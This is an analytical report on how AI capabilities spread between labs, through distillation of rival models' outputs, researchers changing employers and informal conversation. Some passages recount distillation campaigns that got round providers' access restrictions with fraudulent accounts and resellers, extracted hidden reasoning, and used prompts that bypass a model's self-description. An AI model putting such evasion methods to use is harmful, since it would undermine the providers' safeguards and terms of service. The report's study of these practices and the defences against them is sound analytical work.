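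A rival model's outputs reveal some know-how, especially when they include its reasoning. An engineer who reads a few hundred worked solutions can see how the model breaks up a problem, how often it checks itself and how long it keeps going after a mistake. This shows the engineer what behaviour to aim for in training. Final answers reveal much less of this.

The leading closed labs therefore hide most of their models' reasoning from customers. OpenAI calls this protected reasoning and says in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (September 2026) that extracting it can help others reproduce a model's capabilities. DeepSeek, by contrast, let users read R1's reasoning in full and released the model under a licence that permits distillation.

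### What R1 gave to Qwen

DeepSeek itself did the best-documented distillation, training several sizes of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5 on about 800,000 examples of around 5,000 tokens each, or roughly 4 billion tokens in total. Epoch AI compared the resulting models' scores with R1's on three tests: AIME, a demanding mathematics competition for school students; MATH, a set of somewhat easier competition problems; and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

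| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Four billion tokens is very little text, and Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on nearly 4,000 times as much. But Alibaba had already trained the students on a huge amount of ordinary text, and distillation taught them a way to use what they knew. The comparison by active parameters also makes the largest student look closer in size to R1 than it is. R1 has 671 billion parameters in total, so the 32-billion-parameter student needs far less memory.

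Epoch AI classifies this as distillation in the strict sense, using R1's full output probabilities. DeepSeek's R1 paper instead describes ordinary fine-tuning on the 800,000 samples. If the paper is right, the example is more relevant to rival labs, because anyone who could collect the same text could have trained the same student models.

The student models needed several times less pre-training compute than developers normally need for similar GPQA scores, and orders of magnitude less for similar MATH scores. Epoch AI doesn't trust these figures because they vary so much between the two tests. It instead asks how much compute a developer saves while keeping about 95% of the teacher's performance across many domains.

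There is little evidence on how much compute distillation saves. Olmo 3's sixfold saving in tokens is only an upper bound. OpenAI's small models seem to have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from, and in one comparison human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. Savings in tokens or parameters don't convert directly into savings in compute. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation cuts compute several-fold, which would narrow a tenfold gap between two labs without closing it.

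If distillation cuts the compute needed for a given score by a factor of four, a lab with 10 units of compute could roughly match the scores of a lab with 40. A rival with 100 would still have 2.5 times as much effective compute. A better optimiser keeps reducing the compute a lab needs for later models, but distillation requires a stronger model to learn from, so it helps little once the lab has caught up.

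### Where distillation runs out

The clearest limit in the Qwen figures is the student's size. Between R1 and the 7-billion-parameter student, the MATH score falls by only 4.5 points, but GPQA falls by 22.4 and AIME by 24.3. The smallest student scores 33.8% on GPQA, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad capabilities.

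If a distilled model matches its teacher on a few well-known benchmarks, that is weak evidence that it matches the teacher on other work. A developer who wants a good MATH score can collect mathematics answers and train on little else, and the resulting model may be mediocre at other tasks. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's small models often do worse on tasks that involve recalling a lot of knowledge.

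To build a model that can reason over many kinds of task, a lab usually has to do its own reinforcement learning. Nathan Lambert, a researcher whom Epoch AI cites on this point, argues that distillation can't replace it. The lab still has to build practice environments and run the training, which takes skills that distillation doesn't transfer.

Distillation makes reinforcement learning easier. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, explains that a model that has first imitated good solutions can solve more of the problems in reinforcement learning, so it learns from harder examples. In GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, a model learns nothing from a problem if all its attempts succeed or all fail. If it makes eight attempts at each problem and has a 1% chance of success on each attempt, it learns from only about 8% of problems. If imitation raises that chance to 20%, it learns from about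 83%. A lab that starts from a rival's answers can therefore skip much of the slow early stage, but it has to do the rest of the training itself.

The teacher's owner can also withhold its best model's outputs by selling the model only to selected customers or keeping it in-house. The student's developers then have to train on the outputs of older models.

### The accusations

According to Just Security, a law and policy website, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China early in 2026 that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from US models for distillation and had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions. On 23 February Anthropic gave the first detailed figures, saying that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it said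 the labs had used resellers.

Anthropic published the number of exchanges but not their length. Epoch AI, following a suggestion by Lambert, assumes 10,000 tokens per exchange. That assumption gives rough sizes for all three campaigns.

| Company | Exchanges, by Anthropic's count | Tokens at 10,000 per exchange | What the company was after, by Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 1.5 billion | Reasoning, grading, politically safe answers |
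| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | 34 billion | Tool use, coding, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 130 billion | Coding and tool use |

Lambert thinks data on MiniMax's scale could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. DeepSeek's exchanges with Claude total less than half the number of examples it used to train the Qwen students, and some of those exchanges were for grading. On Anthropic's numbers, Claude can't have contributed much to DeepSeek's models during that campaign, although DeepSeek may have used other models or accounts that Anthropic didn't find.

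In April the White House circulated a memo about campaigns to distil US models. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, added that the distilled models' abilities may not hold up as detection improves. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that in September Anthropic accused Moonshot of passing almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts in ten days. By then Anthropic had counted campaigns by seven Chinese labs.

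Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made the strongest claim that month in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) as well as the three companies Anthropic had named. They said the companies had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness, and that distillation was the core of their AI development rather than a supplement to it. They also called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it omits the cost of the distilled data. DeepSeek had said when it published the figure that it covered only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments.

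On 30 September OpenAI described a campaign to extract protected reasoning from its models. Hindustan Times' *Chinese AI giants DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* reports that the activity began on 1 July and peaked on 24 and 25 July at 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users. OpenAI then found related activity among more than 15,000 users and had stopped it by 28 July. OpenAI linked a core part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot.

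In October The Information, citing people with direct knowledge, reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on outputs from OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, to train DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash 1017 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. None of the three companies immediately responded to Reuters, according to NDTV's *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models*.

### What outsiders can check

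Anthropic, OpenAI and the agencies ask readers to trust their attribution. Anthropic bases its own on internet addresses, payment methods, and the timing and metadata of requests. It says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. That is the kind of evidence a company would need, but Anthropic has published none of the logs. Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link it drew to Moonshot. OpenAI also didn't disclose how many of the users had ties to Moonshot, which models they targeted or how often they succeeded, and it said the attempts weren't necessarily successful.

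In early July, researchers unconnected with these campaigns recovered some protected reasoning from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models, reported it to the companies, and then could no longer recover any, according to Tom's Hardware. This makes a successful campaign plausible but doesn't show that Moonshot ran one.

The agencies say DeepSeek distilled a dozen US models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Their list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, after that period ended and months after DeepSeek released R1. Some of the listed models could have helped train later updates of R1 and V3, but the agencies don't distinguish between versions. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which anyone can download and run without an account. The advisory may rest on good intelligence that the agencies can't publish, but they should have been more careful with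 its details.

Some of the evidence comes from Chinese models' answers about their own identity. Researchers led by the Chinese Academy of Sciences used prompts that bypass a model's usual description of itself, then scored how readily each model revealed a foreign origin. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese research details distillation for military use* reports that Alibaba's Qwen-Max identified itself as Claude and DeepSeek-V3 named OpenAI as its maker. These answers don't prove distillation, although Jamestown treats them as proof. The web contains a lot of text written by Claude and ChatGPT, so a model can pick up their names from ordinary training data. Epoch AI describes a related method that compares the words each model overuses. The results suggest that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Gemini's, but Epoch AI isn't sure how much weight to give them.

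Published research is better evidence that the practice is common. For the November report, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, job advertisements, company disclosures and government documents, and found that distillation had moved from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use. In an April 2025 paper, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material in languages other than Chinese, scoring the answers and training smaller Qwen models on them. But the public record doesn't establish how many fraudulent accounts there were, which companies were behind them or how much they contributed to any flagship model.

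That contribution matters most for know-how, and people close to the companies disagree about it. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The second view fits the public evidence better, because nobody could have learned DeepSeek's latent attention or Moonshot's work on Muon from a rival model's answers.

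The accusers also have interests at stake. Anthropic has long supported export controls on chips, and it argues that distillation makes the controls look less effective than they are because Chinese labs' progress depends in significant part on US models. OpenAI and Anthropic both lose business to cheaper Chinese models. These interests don't make the allegations false, but they are a reason to ask for the logs.

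The Chinese side has mostly denied theft and defended distillation. Moonshot said in July that it had not created Kimi K3 by distillation, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said that month that it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models. A Chinese embassy called the White House's April claims "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. A May rebuttal from Fudan University (2026) describes distillation as a widely accepted industry technique. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, reports that China threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models. At a July meeting in Chengdu, Chinese officials told US counterparts that they were open to acting against real theft of intellectual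 property, but made no concrete commitments.

Distillation itself is legal. The allegations mainly concern breaches of service agreements. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* notes that nobody has proved them in court or published technical records supporting the Astra claims.

### Closing the tap

Companies have tried to make their models harder to learn from. Anthropic said in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) that early evidence suggested new methods had cut the data distillers harvest by 90 to 99%. It put the false positive rate of its safeguards below 0.1%, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, and said it had banned tens of thousands of accounts.

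A campaign of 130 billion tokens, roughly the size of MiniMax's, would shrink to 13 billion after a 90% cut and to 1.3 billion after a 99% cut. DeepSeek's Qwen students trained on about 4 billion, so a determined lab could still collect plenty at the lower end of Anthropic's range but might not at the upper end. Anthropic can also count only the harvesting it detects. Martindale notes that buying other people's conversations with a model is harder to block.

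One company's defences may also just move the problem to another company. People cited in the reporting on Astra said Anthropic's restrictions had pushed DeepSeek and Moonshot towards OpenAI, whose defences they considered looser. If so, the restrictions reduced the amount of Claude output in Chinese training data by much more than they reduced the total from US models.

Anthropic can also respond to distillation without banning accounts. When its software classifies a request to Claude Fable as distillation, a weaker model answers and the user gets a notice, according to a passage quoted in *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards*. The US agencies recommend subtly altering the answers to suspected distillers. That could spoil a rival's training data without warning it, but a misclassified customer would get worse answers and have no way of knowing.

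### American labs and one another's models

The leading US labs also forbid each other to train on their models' outputs. OpenAI's service agreement generally prohibits customers from using its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's terms forbid training competing systems without permission. These terms apply equally to a Chinese start-up and a competitor in San Francisco, but they matter more for the San Francisco company because it is within reach of US courts and has lawyers who review contracts.

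In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. Liberal.gr's *Η Anthropic διακόπτει την πρόσβαση της OpenAI στα μοντέλα Claude*, a Greek summary of TechCrunch's report, says that OpenAI had connected Claude to internal tools to compare it with its own models on coding, writing and safety. Anthropic's spokesperson said that OpenAI's technical staff had also used Anthropic's coding tools before the release of GPT-5, in breach of its terms. OpenAI called its use standard industry practice and said its own models remained available to Anthropic. Anthropic continued to allow OpenAI access to Claude for evaluation and safety work.

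The complaint was that OpenAI had used Claude as a tool and a benchmark, not that it had trained on Claude's answers. A lab that tests a competitor's model carefully can learn which skills to work on, and engineers who write code with it may work faster, but neither use reveals the method behind the model. The US agencies say MiniMax also used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, for its internal software.

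Some US companies have permission to distil another company's models. The Information reported that Amazon engineers were distilling Anthropic's models into smaller ones for internal use, according to The Decoder's *Amazon engineers are reportedly distilling Anthropic models to cut costs*. A person familiar with the matter said that Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, has certain rights to do so, and that Apple has a similar arrangement for Google's Gemini. Such a licence lets a partner have a cheaper model without giving it Anthropic's or Google's training method.

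US labs can also train on outputs from Chinese models. Epoch AI reports, only as hearsay, that Anthropic trained on data from DeepSeek's models. Outputs from an open-weight model would be the easiest for any lab to train on, because the lab can run the model on its own chips, read its full probabilities and generate as much text as it likes without the developer seeing the traffic. But a lab whose own model is stronger has less to gain, unless the open model is better at a narrow skill or the lab wants cheap text.

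Distillation mostly helps companies that are behind. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are close enough in capability that each has fewer general skills to copy from the others' answers, and copying those answers wouldn't reveal the private training methods behind them. Those methods can spread when engineers change jobs, since service agreements don't stop someone who helped train Claude from joining OpenAI.

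## Researchers who move between labs

Researchers often move between AI labs, taking with them years of experience of how their old employer trains its models. In June 2026 Noam Shazeer, who co-led Google's Gemini models, left for OpenAI. Within a day of his move, John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure model AlphaFold, left Google for Anthropic. Neither could lawfully take Google's code or documents, but their new employers gained their skills and whatever they remembered.

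### What a researcher can carry

A researcher who changes labs can't memorise a whole training pipeline, but she can remember which ideas her old lab used, roughly which settings it chose, which projects it abandoned, and how a failing run looks at the start. Of the four layers of know-how, she takes with her all of the fact and the idea, a rough version of the recipe, and her own part of the skill.

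What a researcher remembers about failed experiments can be valuable to her next lab. Suppose a lab has ten plausible ways to stabilise a reinforcement learning run, only one of them works, and each takes one large experiment to test. If the lab tries them in random order, it needs 5.5 experiments on average to find the right one. A new colleague who remembers which one worked at her last job cuts this to one, because the lab still has to check the method on its own model. A colleague who remembers only four that failed cuts it to 3.5. Since most of the labs' compute spending goes to experiments, savings like these add up. But a remembered failure can also mislead, because a method that failed on one lab's data may work on another's.

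Recipes go out of date quickly. If development gets three times cheaper each year, as in Epoch AI's trend, a lab still using last year's best recipe would pay about three times as much as necessary for the same result. Judgement about which experiments to use chips on probably stays useful for longer, because it doesn't depend on any particular recipe.

### What the law forbids

California does not enforce clauses that bar an employee from joining a competitor. Mondaq's *File First, Pay Later* describes two laws that strengthened this ban in January 2024. They let employees sue over such clauses, extend the ban to agreements from other states, and require employers to tell staff that existing clauses are void. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California, so a researcher there can leave one lab and join another without a waiting period.

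Trade-secret law still applies after a researcher changes labs. A trade secret is information that has value because competitors don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act forbids acquiring such information by improper means, disclosing it or using it. Training settings can be a trade secret even if a researcher has them only in her head, and the confidentiality agreement she signed remains in force.

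Companies find it much harder to police what researchers remember than the files they take. In many US states, a company can argue that a former employee in a similar job will inevitably use its secrets. California rejects that argument, according to *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, an analysis by the Boston law firm Beck Reed Riden. A company there has to show that someone acquired, disclosed or used a secret. In a 2020 case that Apple won as the defendant, a California court held that a company can't sue a former employee for using their own knowledge to benefit a new employer, because such a suit would amount to a non-compete clause after the fact.

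Labs can take legal action more easily when a departing researcher copies files. As one of about 20 early engineers on xAI's Grok models, Xuechen Li had broad access to the company's confidential material. According to the San Francisco Standard's *xAI sues former engineer, alleging he stole trade secrets* (2025), xAI alleges that he copied documents to a personal system on the day he gained access to about $7 million from share sales, resigned three days later to join OpenAI, and then admitted the copying in writing. In September 2025, the US District Court for the Northern District of California barred him from generative-AI work at any competitor until xAI had confirmed the deletion of its files (*Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order*, 2025). OpenAI withdrew its job offer. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reported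 that he also faced a criminal investigation.

xAI's separate suit against OpenAI failed. OpenAI (2025) denied in its answer that it had improperly encouraged xAI's staff to leave. In February 2026 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint and gave xAI a chance to amend it. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026), she wrote that it pointed to eight employees who had left for OpenAI at around the same time but not to any misconduct by OpenAI.

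xAI's amended version centred on a presentation that Li allegedly gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. By xAI's account, his slides covered its training recipes, the methods that had given the best results, details of its internal training and the problems its engineers had found. In June the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Without Leave to Amend* ended the case. Lin held that asking a candidate about past work is a routine part of hiring and doesn't amount to encouraging theft. She also found that xAI had given no good reason to think the interviewers should have recognised a trade secret. Even if they had, she wrote, passive receipt of a secret is not misappropriation.

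The listed slides cover roughly what one lab would want to know about another's reinforcement learning, and a candidate could explain much of it in an hour. The ruling doesn't establish whether Li did. Under the ruling, a candidate who reveals secrets can still be sued, but a lab that only listens faces much less risk. Other judges may disagree, since one district court's ruling doesn't bind them.

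xAI's valuation of the material deserves some scepticism. It claimed that the stolen technology could save competitors billions of dollars and years of effort. It also claimed that OpenAI lagged in reinforcement learning and post-training, although OpenAI had released the first widely used reasoning model.

A company that can prove theft may still be unable to prove that a rival used what it received. A rival that uses a stolen customer list has to contact the customers, but a training trick may leave no visible trace in the model. The law firm Beck Reed Riden suggests looking for progress that is too fast to be independent. In a 2019 case about self-driving cars, a court accepted expert testimony that a new company could not have developed on its own the driving abilities it demonstrated ten weeks after a former executive of the plaintiff left. Frontier labs improve their models all the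 time, so a sudden improvement is weaker evidence that one of them used a rival's secrets.

The main 2026 case still in the courts is about devices rather than training techniques. Apple sued OpenAI in July, alleging among other things that OpenAI's hardware chief had used Apple's internal project names to question candidates about unreleased products and had asked them to bring actual parts to interviews. OpenAI denied the allegations. On 27 November it filed counterclaims, alleging that an employee took confidential plans back to Apple after six months at OpenAI, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets*. If the case reaches a judgment, it may clarify how specific an interviewer's questions can be before they amount to trade secret theft.

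British employers have more room to delay a move. English courts will enforce a non-compete clause if it goes no further than the employer reasonably needs to protect interests such as confidential information. An employer can also keep a departing employee on the payroll but away from work until the notice period ends (garden leave). Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*, writes that London-based DeepMind was reportedly holding some researchers to non-compete clauses of six to twelve months on full pay. On Epoch AI's trend, a recipe falls behind the current best by a factor of about 1.7 in six months and 3 in a year. Much of what a researcher knew would therefore be out of date by the time she could join a rival, though the wait would affect her skill less.

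### Counting the moves

Zeki Data, a British data company, made the most detailed recent count. It used public information from August 2026 to track 20,900 people in research and advanced-engineering jobs at 10 companies (Nolan, 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*). The count excludes managers and executives, so it misses some of the people who know most about a lab's plans. Relying on public information may also lead to an undercount.

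The venture capital firm SignalFire provides an earlier baseline in its 2025 report on technology hiring, which calculated how many of each company's hires from the previous two years still worked there. Its figures cover employees in general, whereas Zeki counts only technical staff.

| Company | Recent hires still employed (SignalFire, 2025) | Hires per departure (Zeki) | Share of people leaving DeepMind who joined this company (Zeki, year to August 2026) |
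|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 in 2025 | 25% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | About 2 in the third quarter of 2026 | – |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 in 2025 | 14% |
| Meta | 64% | 3 in 2025 | 21% |

The ratio of hires to departures is a poor measure of how much know-how leaves a lab. A lab that loses 100 researchers in a year has a ratio of 2 if it hires 200 and a ratio of 22 if it hires 2,200, but 100 people have left either way. Much of Anthropic's high ratio reflects growth, since its research and engineering staff grew by about 152% a year, compared with 27% at DeepMind. SignalFire's retention figures are more useful. By mid-2025, a third of OpenAI's recent hires had left, compared with about a fifth at Anthropic and DeepMind.

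Three frontier labs took 60% of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026. A year earlier, SignalFire found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way, and almost 11 times as likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic. If people take know-how with them, Anthropic has gained more of it from OpenAI and DeepMind than they have gained from Anthropic.

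Not all of these people could explain how to train Gemini. Zeki classed only 19.2% of those leaving DeepMind as specialists in language models or multimodal systems, which handle images and sound as well as text. Jumper belongs partly among the non-specialists, since he was known for his work on protein structures, though a chemistry laureate may well pick up other things at Google. Shazeer's move is more relevant. He co-wrote the 2017 Transformer paper, but anyone can read that, so the private knowledge he could bring to OpenAI is mainly what Google has learned since then about training Gemini.

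Some researchers leave a lab and later return to it. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, had hired 20 OpenAI staff for her start-up Thinking Machines Lab before she announced it in February 2025. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reports that Lilian Weng became the fourth co-founder to leave Thinking Machines within a year, and cites a report by The Information that she was returning to OpenAI. A returning employee can bring back what she learned elsewhere, including whether an approach worked that OpenAI had not pursued.

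Researchers also move in groups. Two more AlphaFold researchers followed Jumper to Anthropic shortly after he left. A group can carry know-how that no single member has, because one person may understand the data and another the training runs. The old employer loses the departing members' knowledge, and the colleagues who remain have to rebuild a working team.

### What economists have measured

Economists call the gain from a recruit's experience elsewhere "learning by hiring." Older studies followed engineers and information technology (IT) workers. In the best-known study of IT workers, Tambe and Hitt (2014) found that companies hiring experienced IT staff from IT-intensive employers gained the equivalent of 20–30% of what those employers earned on their own IT investment. That resembles a spillover rate of 0.2 to 0.3, the share of a company's research benefit that rivals get without paying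 for it. But the estimate covers ordinary companies installing business software, where good practice is often already written down.

Wang, Feng and Sun (2025), in *AI Spillover is Different*, applied the method to AI workers. They used about 460 million US job records from 2010 to 2023, identified AI workers by keywords in job titles and descriptions, and traced their moves to 3,502 listed companies. For each hiring company they calculated

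P = Σᵢ sᵢ aᵢ

where aᵢ is the share of AI workers in the staff of source company i, and sᵢ is the share of the hiring company's AI recruits who came from there. If three of a company's four AI recruits came from a firm where 2% of staff work on AI, and one came from a firm where 10% do, then P is 0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 10% = 4%. The researchers then tested whether companies with a higher P had higher sales than others with similar capital, materials and staff.

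Firms with a higher P did have higher sales, but only slightly. The estimated coefficient was about 0.005, so doubling P goes with about 0.35% more sales. The comparable coefficient for IT workers is four to six times as large. Wang and colleagues point out that AI workers are only about 0.2% of the workforce, against 2% for IT workers, and conclude that the AI effect is two to three times as large as the IT effect relative to the number of workers.

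The researchers acknowledge that better companies may simply find it easier to recruit from AI-intensive employers. To account for this, they used differences between states in how strictly courts enforce non-compete clauses, which affect who can move but shouldn't otherwise affect the hiring company's sales. The effect stayed positive, but its size changed enough that they drew conclusions only about its direction.

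Their other main result is less convincing. Hiring from AI-intensive companies no longer had a clear effect of its own once they accounted for whether the source companies were flat, meaning they had few layers of management. But they measured flatness by dividing the number of employees by the number of management levels, counting at most 12 levels, so the measure mostly reflects size. A company with 100,000 employees and 10 levels scores 10,000, while a start-up with 60 employees and three levels scores 20. The result may mean that companies gain more when they recruit from big employers, as the older research found for IT.

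Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, looked at company value instead. They used a database of about 535 million employment records to map AI workers' moves between listed companies in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia for each year from 2010 to 2022. They then scored each company with PageRank, which is high when a company hires from others that attract many AI workers.

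A company one standard deviation higher on this score was worth about 2.3% more the following year, after accounting for its size and the number of AI workers it employed. Companies that rose sharply in the network were later worth about 10% more than similar companies that had not. The evidence for higher earnings was weaker. The higher valuations may reflect investors and job-seekers liking the same companies. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure knowledge transfer directly.

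Their map also shows AI hiring concentrating in fewer companies, though not always in the same ones. The top tenth of companies received 73% of AI hires in 2022, up from 56% in 2010. But in the United States, about 27% of the companies at the centre of the AI hiring network lost that position each year, compared with about 10% in the network for other workers. It is apparently easier in AI than elsewhere for a company to reach the centre by spending on hiring.

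For frontier labs, these papers support little more than the direction of the effect. They cover listed firms, which leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic because both were private. Sales and market value are also only indirect measures of whether a lab trains a better model on the same chips. Evidence from particular labs is better for that question, although there are only a few of them.

### Meta's hiring drive

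In 2025 Meta had plenty of chips, a large research staff and a published record of training strong models. But Llama 4 disappointed many developers when it came out in April, and Meta had no reasoning model of its own on the market that summer, even though DeepSeek had published its method for training R1 in January. Meta probably lacked people with experience of making such a method work at scale more than it lacked the idea, though poor organisation or other priorities could also explain the delay.

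Meta then recruited from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic for a new superintelligence group led by Alexandr Wang, who had run the data-labelling company Scale AI. Shengjia Zhao, who had helped create ChatGPT at OpenAI, became the group's chief scientist. Wang, Feng and Sun cite reports of pay packages worth $200 million to $500 million.

Such offers could make sense if skill makes chips more productive. A researcher who made a $10 billion annual compute budget 5% more productive would be worth $500 million a year, even without bringing any secrets from rivals. Labs may also have been paying partly for a researcher's reputation, or to keep the researcher away from a competitor.

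Axios reports that several of Meta's prized recruits soon left, some for OpenAI. In October 2025 Meta also cut more than 600 jobs in its AI division. The new group released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, roughly nine months after the main wave of hiring. That was enough time for recruits to influence the experiments and a final training run, so the timing fits the idea that they brought know-how with them.

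The timing fits other explanations equally well. Meta could have used more compute than it did for Llama 4. Wang's background was in training data, and better data can improve a model without a rival's secrets. Meta could also have distilled other companies' models.

A better score would be weak evidence of how much the recruits' knowledge helped. Suppose a new Meta model performed as well as one trained with 12 times its predecessor's effective compute, and Meta had used four times as much actual compute. Technique and data would account for the remaining factor of three. If distillation contributed a factor of two, a factor of 1.5 would be left for everything else, including better data and whatever the recruits knew. If it contributed a factor of three, nothing would be left. Epoch AI's guess that distillation gives a several-fold saving is consistent with both cases.

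An outsider would need Meta's training compute and a description of its data to do this calculation with real numbers. A better clue would be a technique that only OpenAI had used before appearing at Meta soon after the hiring, but Meta's shift towards closed models makes this hard to detect. The hiring is good evidence that a rich lab thought experience was scarce and worth buying, but it doesn't show how much of OpenAI's private know-how Meta obtained.

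### Labs founded by rivals' former staff

Know-how that moves with researchers is in some ways easier to trace at a new lab, because the lab starts with no methods of its own. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and several of them had worked on OpenAI's scaling laws. The founders had to rebuild their training software without OpenAI's code. Anthropic released its chatbot Claude in March 2023.

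Elon Musk launched xAI in July 2023 with researchers who had worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and elsewhere, and it released its first Grok model that November. Its team had experience from several labs, whereas Anthropic's founders came mostly from OpenAI. But xAI also had two more years of papers and open-weight models to draw on, so its faster start isn't evidence that mixing people from several labs gives better results.

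The success of both companies is fairly strong evidence that a small group of experienced people, given enough money and time, can rebuild a competitive training operation without their old employer's files.

Anthropic and xAI could not have kept up on their founders' experience alone, because they also needed a great deal of money for compute. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, an increase of about 90-fold in the annual rate. xAI built one of the world's largest computing clusters.

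Two less successful labs suggest that anyone who looks only at Anthropic and xAI will overestimate what a group of departing researchers can achieve. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, started Safe Superintelligence, and Murati started Thinking Machines. Both founders knew OpenAI's methods well, but neither company is usually listed among the frontier labs. Safe Superintelligence also lost its chief executive to Meta. Both companies are younger than Anthropic and xAI, and Safe Superintelligence has pursued research rather than products, so their records don't show that know-how is worthless without compute.

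Anthropic's founders also can't have relied only on what they learned at OpenAI. If development has become three times cheaper each year, it has become about 240 times cheaper (3⁵) over five years, and nearly all of that saving came from work done after they left. They took with them the ability to choose good experiments and recognise good researchers, and then kept hiring. Engineers arriving from OpenAI and DeepMind regularly brought more recent experience, although many of them presumably came because Anthropic was already doing well.

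Recruits' inside knowledge of their old employer ends the day they leave, so a lab that wants to know what a rival found last week has to hear it from someone who still works there.

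## Conversation, rumour, shared suppliers and accidental leaks

Many researchers at rival AI labs know one another from university or an earlier job, and they sometimes discuss work in progress when they meet at conferences and parties. Some of this information reaches journalists and the companies that sell chips, cloud computing and training data to several labs. Labs have little control over these channels and nobody records what passes through them, so the evidence is mostly expert opinion, along with a few documented cases.

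### What fits into a conversation

Ten of the experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted met at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 to discuss how outsiders might obtain a lab's techniques. The participants consistently treated human sources as the most serious threat. They worried about employees accidentally revealing something in casual talk, at a social event or in a conference presentation, which technical controls alone can't prevent. RAND had earlier listed ways to steal a model's weights, and it added six more for techniques, including drawing a secret out of someone in conversation and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. The experts rated human weaknesses as highly feasible to exploit, even for an amateur with a few days and $1,000.

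These ratings describe what an attacker could do, and RAND did not count actual leaks. Gossip can also spread secrets between labs without theft. A researcher might hear something useful from a friend over dinner, and the friend may not realise that it was secret.

Whether know-how can spread through conversation depends largely on how long it takes to explain. Someone can say "They send each token through two experts out of sixteen" in a few seconds. A training pipeline of 50,000 lines, at ten words a line, would take about 56 hours to read aloud, and no listener would remember it. Numerical settings, for example, fall in between. A researcher may remember a few, but settings that suit her lab's model may not suit her friend's.

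A conversation can therefore pass on the fact that something works, the idea behind it, or the news that an approach failed, but not the full recipe or the skill to run it. The listener has to supply those, so a hint is most useful to another frontier lab, which has a working pipeline to try it in.

### The 2.5-month estimate

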